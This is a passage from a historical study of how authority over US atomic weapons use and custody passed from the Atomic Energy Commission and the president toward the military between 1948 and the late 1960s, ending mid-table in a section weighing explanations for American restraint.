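Butterworth exaggerated in saying the president had no alternative. Truman could have refused, and the Commission still held the bombs. But Butterworth was right that the plans made it hard to refuse. Months before NSC-30, the U.S. Air Force's *The United States Air Force and Atomic Warfare* (1948), a letter to the head of Strategic Air Command, had stated that the country's security depended on the Air Force's ability to wage sustained atomic war. HARROW, the emergency plan that required thirty bombs in thirty days, was based on the same reasoning.

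In May 1948 Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, briefed him on the Joint Chiefs' emergency plan for war with the Soviet Union, which relied on an atomic air offensive. Truman reportedly disliked this dependence and asked for an alternative plan that used only conventional weapons. Planners began work on one, but in late July, with Berlin under blockade, Forrestal had the Joint Chiefs put atomic planning first, and the alternative lapsed. If this account is right, Forrestal didn't reduce the president's authority over atomic use, but he ended the planning that would have made it easier for Truman to refuse it.

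NSC-30 did not give the planners the guidance they wanted either. On 20 December 1948 Vannevar Bush asked in a letter when, and against what objectives, the country would use atomic, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. The Defense Department paper that describes the Council's vote lists his questions as unresolved. According to that paper, Truman also kept the subject out of public view that month. He decided against releasing a report on the 1946 bomb tests at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. The report included a suggestion to reconsider the tradition of never attacking an aggressor first. On 31 December he stopped Admiral Parsons from publishing a magazine article that played down the bomb's military importance.

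On 6 April 1949 Truman said publicly that he "would not hesitate" to order another atomic attack if the welfare of the United States and the world's democracies depended on it.

### The press conference of 30 November 1950

The Korean War made the question of authority public. In late November 1950 large Chinese forces attacked and drove back the mostly American United Nations troops in North Korea. At his press conference on 30 November, Truman said that the United States would take whatever steps the military situation required. A reporter asked whether this included the atomic bomb. Truman replied, "That includes every weapon that we have" (Truman Library transcript, 1950).

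A reporter asked Truman whether this meant active consideration of the bomb, and he said there had always been active consideration of its use. He immediately added that he did not want to see it used, because it was a terrible weapon that would kill innocent men, women and children. When reporters returned to the subject, he made things worse. One asked whether the targets would be military or civilian, and Truman said the military people would have to decide. Another asked whether he would wait for the United Nations, and he said the commander in the field would "have charge of the use of the weapons, as he always has".

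Truman seemed to have given the field commander, General Douglas MacArthur, authority to use the atomic bomb. The White House clarified the same day that officials considered every weapon in a war, and that having a weapon always implied considering its use. However, "by law, only the President can authorize the use of the atom bomb", and Truman had not done so. If he did, the field commander would have charge only of its "tactical delivery".

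Wainstein and colleagues mistakenly date this clarification to November 1946, and Knight-Boyle repeats the date. That would put a public claim of sole authority almost two years before NSC-30, but Royall's memorandum shows that senior officials were still unsure about that authority around the time of NSC-30.

Truman's answers were careless but partly accurate as descriptions of policy. NSC-30 had left targets mostly to the military, and field commanders had chosen the day and the city in August 1945. He omitted his own order to use the bomb, the step that mattered most to him.

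### Attlee in Washington

British leaders were alarmed. Clement Attlee, the prime minister, told a cheering House of Commons that evening that he would go to Washington. The Oregon Statesman (1950) reported that he wanted the fullest consultation before anyone decided to use the bomb in Korea.

The Quebec Agreement had given Britain, on paper, a right to consent to atomic use rather than merely be consulted. Knight-Boyle credits the Atomic Energy Act with ending this right, but it formally lapsed only on 7 January 1948, when the United States, Britain and Canada replaced their wartime agreements. For most of the first two and a half years of the atomic monopoly, therefore, Truman kept the decision to himself while Britain still held a written veto. Senators Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper had pressed hard to end that veto.

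Truman's advisers did not want to give any of it back. Their position paper recommended stressing America's reluctance to use the bomb and its wish to coordinate with the British, without making any commitment that restricted American action. On 7 December Truman spoke to Attlee alone and then told the full meeting what he had promised. Jessup (1950) wrote in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large* that Truman called the two governments partners in the matter and said he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, and Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good, "it wasn't made any better by writing it down".

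Truman's advisers undid the promise the next day. Shortly after noon, Truman left the talks for his office with Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett and three others. Lovett reminded him how much trouble the Quebec clause had caused in Congress. Gordon Arneson, Acheson's adviser on atomic energy, drafted two sentences for the joint communiqué, and the British accepted them. In them, Truman expressed his hope that world conditions would never call for the bomb and "his desire" to keep the prime minister informed of developments that might change the situation.

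Informing an ally of developments is a much weaker commitment than consulting it before a decision. The two sides then argued over the minutes. American officials wanted the original promise deleted, on the grounds that Truman had corrected himself. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with Washington but kept it in their own files. According to the National Security Archive's *Consultation is Presidential Business* (2005), the British went home believing that Truman's promise would hold for as long as he was president.

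The British kept trying to get a firmer commitment. In September 1951 the foreign secretary, Herbert Morrison, told Acheson how bad it would be if Britain did not learn that its bases were in use until after a bomb had fallen. Jessup's *US-UK Consultation on Atomic Warfare* records that Acheson saw no difficulty about consulting Britain before using its bases, but said everyone agreed that the United States would retaliate if someone bombed Chicago. Acheson added that the president had to be able to say no if anybody asked whether he had an agreement that prohibited using the bomb in any circumstances.

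The British had more say over the use of their bases than over the bomb in general, because American bombers needed British runways. In January 1952 Truman and Winston Churchill announced that the use of the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision", but "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". The final phrase allowed Washington to skip consultation if it thought there was no time. The administration offered Canada the same terms, which did not cover bombers that took off from American soil or Guam. In June 1952 Churchill heard a false rumour that the United States might use atomic weapons against dams on the Yalu River, and he had to write to Truman to check it.

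Jones (2011), in *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation*, calls the exchanges a "prolonged and uneasy dialogue" in which Washington was determined to keep the decision to itself. American officials sometimes blamed the law. A Canadian official reported in January 1951 that the Atomic Energy Act prevented the United States from promising to consult anyone. The Act did restrict what the Commission could tell foreign governments, but section 6 did not address whom a president might consult before an attack. The stronger reason appears in a State Department paper of April 1951, quoted by Knight-Boyle, which reported unanimous agreement within the government that commitments to others should "in no way" limit the president's authority.

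### Who would advise the president

Truman wanted more advice from within his government than he was willing to accept from allies. In August 1950, after a decision to send nonnuclear components overseas, he wrote that a special committee of the National Security Council had to consider such matters before he approved anything further. The committee's members were the Secretary of State, the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. By April 1951 the Council's staff was studying how the committee should advise him about using the bomb.

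Around the end of 1951 the Joint Chiefs objected that they could not agree to "any other agency interposing itself between them and the President" when they recommended military action, or to another agency having a voice in how, when and where to carry out military operations. They claimed the right to decide, "under the President as the Commander in Chief", where, how, and in what numbers and types to use atomic weapons. They no longer needed to ask, as Royall had, whether they could start an atomic attack themselves. They accepted that the president would decide whether to use the bomb, but they wanted to make nearly all the other decisions about its use.

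The Joint Chiefs had a reasonable case for choosing targets themselves. By law they were the president's principal military advisers, and a commander who has to clear each target with a committee of civilians may lose the battle. An official whose agency made the bombs had no obvious qualification for choosing targets. But the choice was political as well as military, because bombing great cities instead of smaller transport centres might lengthen a war, as Butterworth had argued in 1948.

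Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal as the Commission's chairman, made a narrower reply in May 1952. Dean (1952), in *Memorandum by the Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, pointed out that under the pending study the president would authorize the use of the bomb "under such conditions as may be specified". Those conditions might well limit when and where it could be used. The Joint Chiefs' claim to settle "how, when, and where" therefore seemed to conflict with the president's power, apart from any conflict with the Commission's. Dean wanted the Commission to advise on what the weapons could do, but he did not ask for a vote on targets, and he agreed that the Joint Chiefs should decide how many bombs they needed and how powerful those bombs should be.

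The revised study of June 1952 gave both sides something. The procedure had five main steps:

1. A recommendation to use the bomb would start with the Joint Chiefs, or go to them first if someone else proposed it.
2. The Joint Chiefs would give their reasons and describe in general terms how they meant to use the weapons.
3. The president would meet the special committee and the Joint Chiefs together before making a final decision.
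4. The president would consult leaders of Congress before anyone carried out the decision, if there was time.
5. The president would authorize the Secretary of Defense to use the weapons, under whatever conditions he chose to set.

The meeting would also decide whether to consult or inform other departments, the public, the United Nations and foreign governments, especially those whose bases the bombers needed. The paper expressed the hope that a crisis would build slowly enough for the president to get tentative advice before the last moment, much as Hickerson had wanted four years earlier.

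The arrangement favored the Joint Chiefs. They would speak first, and the paper said the question of using the bomb could hardly arise in practice unless they thought it militarily desirable. The Commission's chairman gained a place at the meeting, which NSC-30 had not given him, but he could only advise. The commissioners had no right to refuse a presidential order to hand over weapons.

On 10 September 1952 the Council's executive secretary circulated the wider settlement between the agencies, *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (Lay, 1952). According to *President and the Bomb*, Truman approved it, and it was perhaps the first document to specify a chain of command for atomic use, from the president to the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary would pass on the president's order but could not veto it. Truman received the study on advice only on 23 October, twelve days before voters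 chose his successor, so for nearly all of his presidency, including the worst months in Korea, he had no settled procedure for hearing the arguments.

### The legal basis

In 1950 the White House claimed that "by law" only the president could authorize the use of the bomb. The State Department made the same claim in 1951, and the Council's staff did in 1952. None of them cited a provision that said so. The staff study quotes section 6's language on delivering weapons to the armed forces. *President and the Bomb* calls the claim incorrect, because no statute directly regulated who could order an atomic attack, and suggests that officials were probably interpreting the rules on custody too broadly.

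This criticism is right about the text, but the White House had a practical point, because nobody could use a bomb in the Commission's custody until the president ordered its delivery. Section 6 was a much weaker safeguard for bombs he had already delivered, and bombs of the time had no locks to physically prevent their use.

The Constitution was a better basis for the president's authority over atomic use. As commander in chief, he can order officers to attack or forbid them to, with any weapon, including an atomic bomb, no matter who stores it. President and the Bomb observes that modern defenders of sole authority rely on this power, and that the argument emerged only after 1950. It appeared soon after that date. The Joint Chiefs referred to the president as commander in chief when describing who would decide on atomic weapons, and the 1952 study relied on his "constitutional powers as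 Commander-in-Chief" for an atomic counterattack after a surprise attack on the United States.

| Basis | What it gave the president | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, section 6 | Power to have the Commission deliver weapons | Who could order an attack with weapons already delivered |
| Commander-in-chief power | Power to order the armed forces to attack or to hold back | Whether he could begin a war without Congress |
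| Declaration of war | Authority from Congress to use all the armed forces | What he could do before Congress voted, or in an undeclared war |
| NSC-30, paragraph 13 | A written rule for his subordinates | Whether a later president would keep it |

The commander-in-chief power explains why a general needs the president's permission, but it does not show that the president can act alone. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and the 1952 study expected Congress to do so before the first atomic attack if time and circumstances allowed. It noted that the usual wording of a declaration would clearly authorize the president to use any weapon. After a surprise attack, he would act at once and consult congressional leaders at the earliest possible moment. In crises between these two cases, he would "doubtless want to consult" them before deciding. The study gave members of Congress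 no power to stop him.

Truman took the decision to use atomic weapons away from the military, and his officials then rejected or avoided every arrangement that would have let someone else refuse him. Congress could have tried to write a requirement for its own consent into the Atomic Energy Act but did not. President Kennedy later told the Danish foreign minister that there was no logical reason for the decision to belong to the president. "History had given him this power," he said, in a conversation that Knight-Boyle quotes.

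Truman came closest to needing these rules in Korea, but that war did not fit the 1952 study well, because Congress had not declared war and nobody had attacked the United States. To order an atomic strike there, Truman would have had to rely on his power as commander in chief in a conflict that Congress was paying for but had never formally authorized. When a reporter asked him on 30 November 1950 whether he needed any action by Congress to go further in Asia, he answered, "Money. Always have to ask them for money."

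## How the armed forces came to hold the weapons, 1949 to 1967

On 6 April 1949 Truman again ruled out military custody of the bombs. On 6 April 1951 he ordered the Commission to hand nine complete bombs to the Air Force. By 1959 the Department of Defense held two thirds of a stockpile of more than 12,000 weapons. No president announced that he was giving up civilian custody. As Wellerstein points out, the change came through many small decisions that each added a little to military control.

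### How many bombs, and on whose word

The 1948 dispute was about who should keep the bombs, not how many to build or how powerful to make them. The Act left those choices to the president, but until 1949 he had little to decide. According to the Department of Defense, officials had based stockpile projections on what the Commission could produce, without working out how many bombs a war would require. After the Berlin crisis, Forrestal came to believe that atomic weapons were the cheapest way to buy security. He and Nichols wanted many more of them, and by then it was technically possible to mass-produce smaller, lighter ones.

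On 26 May 1949 the chairman of the Military Liaison Committee sent the Commission new requirements calling for a substantial increase in production. Lilienthal thought them arbitrary because he saw no solid military or political evaluation behind them. Louis Johnson, who had replaced Forrestal as Secretary of Defense, did nothing to reassure him.

Lilienthal was right that an evaluation was missing. In April Truman had asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess the chances of getting the bombs to their targets and the expected results. The Joint Chiefs replied that this would take a year, and they did not formally assign the study until September. Its findings, which Wainstein and colleagues summarize, appeared in February 1950. The analysts judged that bombers could carry out the atomic part of the war plan if they had bases in Britain, nearly all the military's transport aircraft and larger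 stocks of fuel, and if Soviet air defences were no better than expected. But they thought the whole offensive, including the conventional bombing, was infeasible. The Joint Chiefs had told them to leave out the bombing's effects on Soviet military strength and will to fight.

Truman had meanwhile ordered Admiral Sidney Souers, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, to review the production plans with the help of a special committee. Lilienthal hoped this would let the State Department and the Commission help judge how many weapons the country needed, but he came to fear that Johnson intended to keep both out of military planning. The draft report, ready by 23 September, recommended a large increase. That day, Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb on 29 August. Congress now wanted more weapons too, and Truman approved the expansion in October.

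Lilienthal still held that nothing the Commission had seen justified the increase. The Soviet test was a serious argument against him, though building as many bombs as the factories allowed had never had much strategic logic. His complaint also exposed a gap in the Act. The Commission had no say in targets, and without seeing the full war plans, its chairman could not check the planners' claims about how many bombs they needed.

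Later requirements suggest that someone should have been checking the military's requests for weapons. In congressional hearings in 1956 and 1957, General James Gavin said the Army needed 151,000 nuclear weapons: 106,000 for the battlefield, 25,000 for air defence and 20,000 to support allies. That was about 26 times the country's stockpile in 1957. He estimated that one field army might use 423 warheads in a single day of intense combat, not counting those fired at aircraft.

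### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test also made the old idea of a hydrogen bomb urgent. Such a bomb uses a fission explosion to set off the fusion of hydrogen isotopes, and it could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. At the end of October 1949 the General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against an all-out effort to build one. Most of the members present thought the United States should never make such a weapon, because its main use would be to kill civilians in enormous numbers. Three of the five commissioners, Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, also opposed going ahead, while Strauss and Gordon Dean were in favour.

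Truman gave the question to a committee of Johnson, Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State. Johnson did not want a study of the hydrogen bomb alone, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but he agreed when Acheson and Lilienthal insisted. The committee recommended that the Commission find out whether the weapon was technically feasible. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the Commission to proceed. Lilienthal left office two weeks later.

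Less than six weeks after that order, Truman approved a recommendation to prepare for quantity production of the materials for hydrogen bombs. Nobody yet knew how to make one work, and Hewlett and Duncan describe declining prospects for the Los Alamos design that spring. The bomb was expected to need large amounts of tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The Commission could make tritium only by making less plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. It therefore looked for a reactor that could switch to plutonium if the hydrogen bomb failed, and in May it decided to build two at a new site, later the Savannah River plant in South Carolina. In October, with the country at war in Korea, Truman approved three more reactors at Savannah River and another uranium plant. This expansion cost $1.4 billion, about as much as all the factories and laboratories of the Manhattan Project.

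Civilian research suffered as well. General Electric had been designing a reactor for the Commission to generate electricity and replenish its own fuel. In March 1950 the Commission postponed it indefinitely. About half the staff of General Electric's laboratory went to work on problems at the Hanford plutonium plant, and the rest on a reactor for submarines. Hewlett and Duncan write that the General Advisory Committee endorsed the decision, which also had good technical grounds. Oppenheimer learned only afterwards how much weight the Commission had given to military priorities, and he was displeased.

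The Act gave Truman the right to overrule the Commission and its scientists, and he heard their objections before he did. The Commission could argue for fewer or weaker weapons but could not refuse to build them, so its independence from the armed forces did not limit the arsenal.

### Eleven civilians at Site Baker

By this time soldiers did most of the work of looking after the bombs. Under an agreement of May 1949, members of the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project inspected, maintained, modified and retired weapons at the storage sites, while the Commission supervised. The project had about 1,500 people trained for this work. At Site Baker, one of the permanent sites, the Commission had a staff of eleven, according to the Department of Defense.

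| Staff at Site Baker, about 1950 | Number |
|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | 11 |
| Military assembly teams | 154, in two teams of 77 |
| Other military technical and administrative staff | 140 to 150 |
| Military guards | About 200 |

The Commission could not have run the sites without this help, and it had no plan to replace it. The arrangement also weakened the best technical argument for civilian custody from 1947 and 1948, which was Bradbury's doubt that the services had people capable of keeping the stockpile ready. By 1950 they were keeping it ready every day. The eleven civilians still mattered because an order to release a bomb had to go through them.

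In March 1950, a month after Lilienthal left, the Commission itself proposed giving the Department of Defense custody of the nonnuclear components. Its staff also suggested letting the military do routine maintenance on the cores. In April the Pentagon's general counsel confirmed that the president could order the transfer of whole bombs or parts, and that no law prevented the department from receiving them.

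Wellerstein thinks later commissioners fought less hard for custody than Lilienthal had, either because it seemed less important to them or because they trusted the military more. The Commission made its offer before the Korean War, which supports his view because the offer cannot have been a response to the war. But the offer came after the Soviet test, and a commissioner who expected a nuclear-armed enemy had a reason to compromise regardless of how much he trusted the military.

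### Casings abroad, cores at home

On 14 June 1950 Truman approved the permanent transfer of 90 nonnuclear assemblies for the Mark 4, the new production model, for training. The Special Weapons Project had argued that its teams could prove they were fast enough for the war plans only by assembling real bombs for several days at a stretch.

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. The Joint Chiefs feared that the Soviet Union might attack in Europe while American forces were busy in Asia, and they asked to store nonnuclear components in Britain, close to the bombers. Robert LeBaron, the chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, persuaded the commissioners to support the request. The next day Louis Johnson and Gordon Dean, the Commission's new chairman, took it to Truman, who agreed.

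The Department of Defense dates LeBaron's meeting with the commissioners to 10 June, but the correct date must be 10 July, because the war that prompted the request began on 25 June and Dean became chairman only in July. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Minutes of Forty-Seventh Conference* (1950) lists no regular conference with the committee on either date, so this was probably a special meeting.

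By the end of July there were 89 sets of nonnuclear components in Britain. Truman soon authorized more for Guam and for the aircraft carrier *Coral Sea*, which sailed to the Mediterranean in September. Wainstein and colleagues report that the ship carried 15 sets, while the Department of Defense reports 11. The Air Force consented reluctantly and opposed storing any more on carriers unless Strategic Air Command controlled them. In 1951 two more carriers received permission to store components. In January 1952 Truman authorized storage at American bomber bases in French Morocco, on the understanding that nobody would tell the French.

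The cores stayed in the United States in the Commission's custody, ready to be flown out quickly on the president's order. At the weights of the Nagasaki bomb, 89 sets of nonnuclear components came to about 445 tons, while their plutonium would have weighed around 1,200 pounds, so little was left to transport once the other parts were in place. Moving the heavy parts in advance met most of Forrestal's strongest argument from 1948, that bombs should be near their aircraft, while still leaving the services without a usable weapon. But the restraint on the services was weaker, because arming the bombers in Britain now required only a presidential order and a flight across the Atlantic to deliver the cores.

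### The nine bombs of April 1951

In March 1951 Dean told a meeting with the Military Liaison Committee that the Commission's custody had become an empty concept because the military already did so much of the work. He thought the real question was how to divide the responsibilities sensibly. But he and his colleagues believed that the Commission was still responsible for safeguarding nuclear material, even in weapons the military held. Dean also expected that he and the Secretaries of State and Defense could give the president their views whenever the Joint Chiefs asked for complete weapons.

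Early in April Dean somehow learned that the Joint Chiefs had made such a request without his knowledge, and he called the White House. Truman invited him over on the afternoon of 6 April. To Dean's dismay, the president had already decided to approve the transfer. But according to the Department of Defense, Dean left with the definite impression that Truman would include the State Department and the Commission in any discussion of using the bombs.

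The order covered nine bombs and their cores. Apart from short exercises, the armed forces had not held a complete atomic weapon since the Commission took over the stockpile. Truman assigned the bombs to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force Chief of Staff, who was to serve as the president's personal representative for their custody and as executive agent of the Joint Chiefs.

Making Vandenberg personal custodian was a sensible precaution, because the Act said little about bombs that the president had already delivered to the armed forces. One officer in Washington now answered to Truman for all nine bombs, and General MacArthur, the Far East commander whom Truman dismissed within the week, had no claim to them.

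According to the Department of Defense, the bombs went to Guam in late June, after officials had settled the details of the transfer. An Air Force special weapons unit took charge of them there. If that date is right, the bombs arrived eleven weeks after the president's decision.

Dean objected in April because Truman had decided without hearing him, and his dismay had little to do with custody itself. That same month the Commission joined the Military Liaison Committee in proposing to give the military enough cores to match all the nonnuclear components it already had. The Joint Chiefs rejected the proposal as untimely, without explaining why. Wainstein and colleagues show that the armed forces held a total of nine weapons each year from 1951 to 1953. For two years, then, the military had fewer complete bombs than the Commission had been willing to give it.

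### The Agreed Concepts of September 1952

On 11 December 1951, the Joint Chiefs again told the Secretary of Defense that divided responsibility for the stockpile harmed the country, and that the services needed enough bombs in their own custody to be ready and flexible. Truman referred the question to the National Security Council's special committee, and on 10 September 1952 he approved the committee's answer, the Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons. It also described how his order to use the bomb would go to the Secretary of Defense.

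Under the text Lay circulated, the Department of Defense would have custody of all atomic weapons outside the continental United States, and of as many inside the country as it needed "to assure operational flexibility and military readiness for use". The Commission would keep the rest. The military would guard and run every storage site, including the Commission's, and would let the Commission examine any weapon in military hands. The Department of Defense would state the number and types of weapons it required, the Commission would propose production rates, and the president would decide.

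The committee did not say how many weapons readiness required, or who would settle a disagreement about it. Under the new rule, the Commission would therefore have to show that the military could be ready without a bomb, whereas in 1948 Forrestal had to persuade Truman that a bomb should leave the Commission's custody. The Commission was in a poor position to judge what the war plans required, because it did not write them.

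The committee made military custody subject to the paragraph on use, which reserved for the president the decision to use the weapons. Truman could therefore grant the custody he had refused Forrestal in 1948 and still keep the power he cared about most. He had protected that power partly by keeping the bombs out of military hands. From now on he and his successors would have to rely more on officers obeying orders.

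Truman approved the document only as a basis for more detailed papers, and it did not itself transfer any bombs. Pentagon officials soon tried to go further. A study of the position at the end of September proposed an executive order transferring the entire stockpile, leaving the Commission to set technical standards and carry out major modifications. The Secretary of Defense consulted the Secretary of State and the chairman of the Commission, and the proposal did not advance.

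Truman also remained cautious about where weapons were stored. In 1952 the Joint Chiefs asked to store nonnuclear components in more countries. He was willing to release reasonable numbers for storage in stable countries with enough American troops to protect them, but did not feel justified in "widening the area of risk" beyond that. He remarked that the numbers he had already authorized should be adequate for any plan he knew of, if the services had not overstated their ability to fly components where they were needed. The Joint Chiefs replied that enemy action and poor communications would delay deliveries once a war began, and that storing complete bombs abroad was no riskier than stationing American soldiers there.

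### Eisenhower's order of June 1953

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, the Commission held all but nine of the country's complete weapons. That spring the acting Secretary of Defense asked for all of them, calling the transfer necessary for "operational readiness" in the Department of Defense's *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons*. The arguments were largely those Forrestal had made five years earlier, but the danger had grown because the Soviet Union now had atomic bombs and aircraft to deliver them. The National Security Council planned to discuss the matter on 11 May but postponed the discussion.

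A narrower proposal succeeded. On 8 May the Joint Chiefs recommended sending cores to join the nonnuclear components already overseas, and the Secretary of State and the chairman of the Commission agreed. Eisenhower approved the plan on 20 June with three limits:

- The cores could go only to places where the United States alone had the right to decide on deployment.
- No site or ship could have more cores than it had nonnuclear assemblies.
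- Each location had to have adequate procedures for inspecting the weapons before they arrived.

The first limit confined the cores to Guam and to aircraft carriers, so Eisenhower did not have to negotiate with the British. The second allowed one core for each nonnuclear assembly at those locations, so every assembly there could become a complete bomb. The Joint Chiefs had rejected much the same idea in April 1951.

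Eisenhower acted under section 6 of the Act, as Truman had for the nine bombs. His order was modest in scale, but it removed the physical safeguard from the weapons closest to a possible war. Until then, commanders could not have used the weapons at these locations, apart from the nine complete bombs already on Guam, unless somebody in the United States released the cores. Once the cores arrived, the Commission had no further role, and the only thing preventing a commander from launching an atomic attack was his duty to wait for the president.

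In April 1954 the government obtained authority to send complete weapons to Britain and Morocco, and in June to West Germany. In December Eisenhower also approved a programme to store bombs at air and naval bases inside the United States. He wrote that he would direct the number of weapons in each transfer "in separate actions from time to time". His Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, told the Joint Chiefs, more loosely, that only transfers for later schedules would need the president's approval. The Department of Defense notes the difference and finds no sign that anyone argued about it.

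### How the balance shifted

Wainstein and colleagues give the number of weapons that each side held in these years. The last two columns follow from their figures.

| Year | Commission | Department of Defense | Total | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 438 | 2% |
| 1952 | 823 | 9 | 832 | 1% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1,161 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 1,630 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 2,280 | 34% |
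| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 3,620 | 38% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 5,828 | 39% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 7,402 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 12,305 | 68% |

The Commission's holdings grew in every year but one. In 1959 it had more than nine times as many weapons as in 1951, and more than the whole country had in 1956. Its share fell because the stockpile grew so fast and most of the later growth went to the military. Production and custody were connected because officials could keep a few dozen bombs at a handful of guarded sites until the president sent for them, but found it much harder to manage thousands of weapons for bombers, ships and air defence that way.

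For a few years Eisenhower made an exception for the most powerful weapons. In August 1955 he decided that those above 600 kilotons, nearly thirty times the power of the Nagasaki bomb, would stay in the Commission's custody even when the military stored them at its own bases. The Commission sent small detachments of civilians to live there and look after the cores. Nobody could insert a core into one of these bombs unless the civilian custodian approved and was present.

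This was a stronger form of civilian custody than the Commission had exercised at Sandia in 1947, and the armed forces disliked it. Wilson explained why in an April 1956 letter to Strauss, by then the Commission's chairman. If a base came under threat, crews could fly the bombs to safety, but only without the cores, so the aircraft would have to land again before they could attack. Wilson also worried that a civilian on a warship, "however well disguised by a cover plan", would reveal to an enemy what the ship carried. He proposed that military commanders act as the Commission's agents, since they could follow custody rules as well as any civilian.

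The Commission gave way in stages. In June 1956 it withdrew its civilians from the ships, aircraft and vehicles that carried these weapons and let military officers represent it. From February 1957 officers did so at every base to which the military had dispersed the weapons. The Commission still had legal custody of the largest bombs in the arsenal, but it exercised that custody through military officers, from whom it was supposed to be independent. In February 1959 Eisenhower transferred these bombs to the military too, leaving the Commission with only a reserve at the main storage sites.

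Wellerstein names changing technology as one of three causes of the overall shift to military custody, along with the growing Soviet threat and the Commission's weaker resolve. Newer weapons had the core sealed inside, so civilians no longer had a separate part to keep. He warns against overstating this cause, because designers could have kept the core separate if civilian custody had been the main concern. The timing supports his caution, since Eisenhower sent out the first matching cores in 1953, when bombs still had removable cores, and his dispersal plan for 1959 still included separate components alongside the sealed weapons. For most of the decade, the two-part design made the transfer easier because each president could hand over a little at a time.

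### Predelegation and the last transfers

In June 1955 a practice alert revealed delays in the emergency transfer procedure that the Commission and the Pentagon considered potentially serious. On 4 April 1956 Eisenhower approved a new procedure. If certain senior commanders declared a defence emergency, or if air defence forces went onto a high state of warning, the Commission's custodians would automatically hand over every finished weapon. The transfer would need no further approval from the president, whereas in 1948 Truman had insisted that the bombs would leave the Commission only on his specific order.

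An automatic transfer gave the military weapons but not permission to fire them. Predelegation went further by giving commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. According to the Department of Defense, Eisenhower gave such permission in the same authorization for the air defence of the United States. The Secretaries of State and Defense approved the rules of engagement, and an interim agreement with Canada covered flights over its territory. The case for predelegation was reasonable, since Soviet bombers might reach their targets while an air defence commander was still trying to contact the president. Wellerstein reports that in 1957 Eisenhower issued broader directives that allowed field commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain situations without his explicit approval.

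Predelegation, which gave commanders advance permission to use atomic weapons, depended on the transfers of custody, because a commander could not use a weapon that the Atomic Energy Commission still held. Truman had kept the decision to use the bomb for himself, but Eisenhower allowed certain officers to make it in limited circumstances.

By the time Eisenhower left office in 1961, the country had about 18,000 nuclear weapons, and the military held roughly nine tenths of them. The Commission gave up its remaining custody in 1966 and 1967, under President Lyndon Johnson.

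## Whether the institutions restrained American use of the bomb

When the Commission gave up its last weapons, more than twenty years after Nagasaki, nobody had used another nuclear weapon in war. Civilian custody cannot be the whole reason for this restraint, because the restraint outlasted it. Custody may still have mattered under Truman, when the bomb was new and officers had less practice waiting for a president's order.

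There are three different claims about what civilian custody and presidential control achieved in those years:

- They prevented an attack. Someone would have used the bomb if the Commission had not held it, or if the president had not reserved the decision to himself.
- They raised the cost of an attack. A president could still order one, but he had to act formally, involve more people and wait longer.
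- They only recorded a president's preference. Truman did not want to use the bomb, and he would have refused just as firmly if the Army had kept it.

Custody and the rule in NSC-30 could stop a general who wanted to use the bomb without permission, but not a president, who could order the Commission to deliver bombs and the Air Force to drop them. To show that the institutions prevented an attack, a historian would need to find an officer who was ready to use a bomb and could not get one, or a president whom the Commission talked out of using one. No clear case of either has come to light.

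### Five rival explanations

Wellerstein credits much of the American restraint to Truman's own aversion to the bomb. In Ross's summary of the argument, Truman kept the weapon under his own authority hoping to prevent its use, and his efforts helped establish a norm of non-use. On this view, the institutions were Truman's tools. If so, one would expect him to have held back even when he had plenty of bombs and a war was going badly, and a president without his aversion might have acted differently.

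The political scientist Nina Tannenwald puts more weight on a shared norm. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), she argues that a stigma against nuclear weapons grew after 1945, until leaders no longer thought of them as ordinary arms. She regards the taboo as still forming during the Korean War. If it already influenced officials then, they would likely have worried about how the public and foreign governments would judge an attack, as well as whether it would work.

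David Alan Rosenberg, a historian who reconstructed the early stockpile and war plans from declassified records, pointed out how little the United States could have done with its few bombs. The best evidence for doubt about their effects is *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, May 1949), a report by six officers, two from each service. They estimated the results of an atomic offensive against seventy Soviet cities over about thirty days. They assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because their instructions excluded whether the bombers would get through.

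Even on that assumption, they expected the Soviet Union to lose only 30 to 40 per cent of its industrial capacity, and not permanently. They predicted as many as 2.7 million deaths and 4 million other casualties, together nearly a quarter of the people in the seventy cities. The Soviet government would not surrender, and most of the population would become more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although fuel shortages would gradually weaken it.

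Despite these findings, Harmon and his fellow officers concluded that only the bomb could quickly do serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and that for national security "the advantages of its early use would be transcending". The report is good evidence that an atomic attack would not have won a war by itself, but it also suggests that senior officers would have wanted to use the bomb at once if a war with the Soviet Union had begun.

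The Soviet army was another reason not to start a war. Condit (1996) writes in the official history *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* that tight budgets left the Joint Chiefs with a strategy that conceded the initial loss of Western Europe. An attack on the Soviet Union would therefore have exposed America's allies to occupation. But America's weakness on the ground also made the bomb more attractive if the Soviet army attacked first. The United States had little else to stop it with, so Soviet strength does not explain restraint in a war that Moscow began.

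The simplest explanation is that there was no occasion to use the bomb. American planners wanted it mainly for a war with the Soviet Union, and that war never came.

The table sets these explanations beside civilian custody and compares them with the two main crises of Truman's presidency after 1945.

| Explanation | What it leads us to expect | 1948 | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
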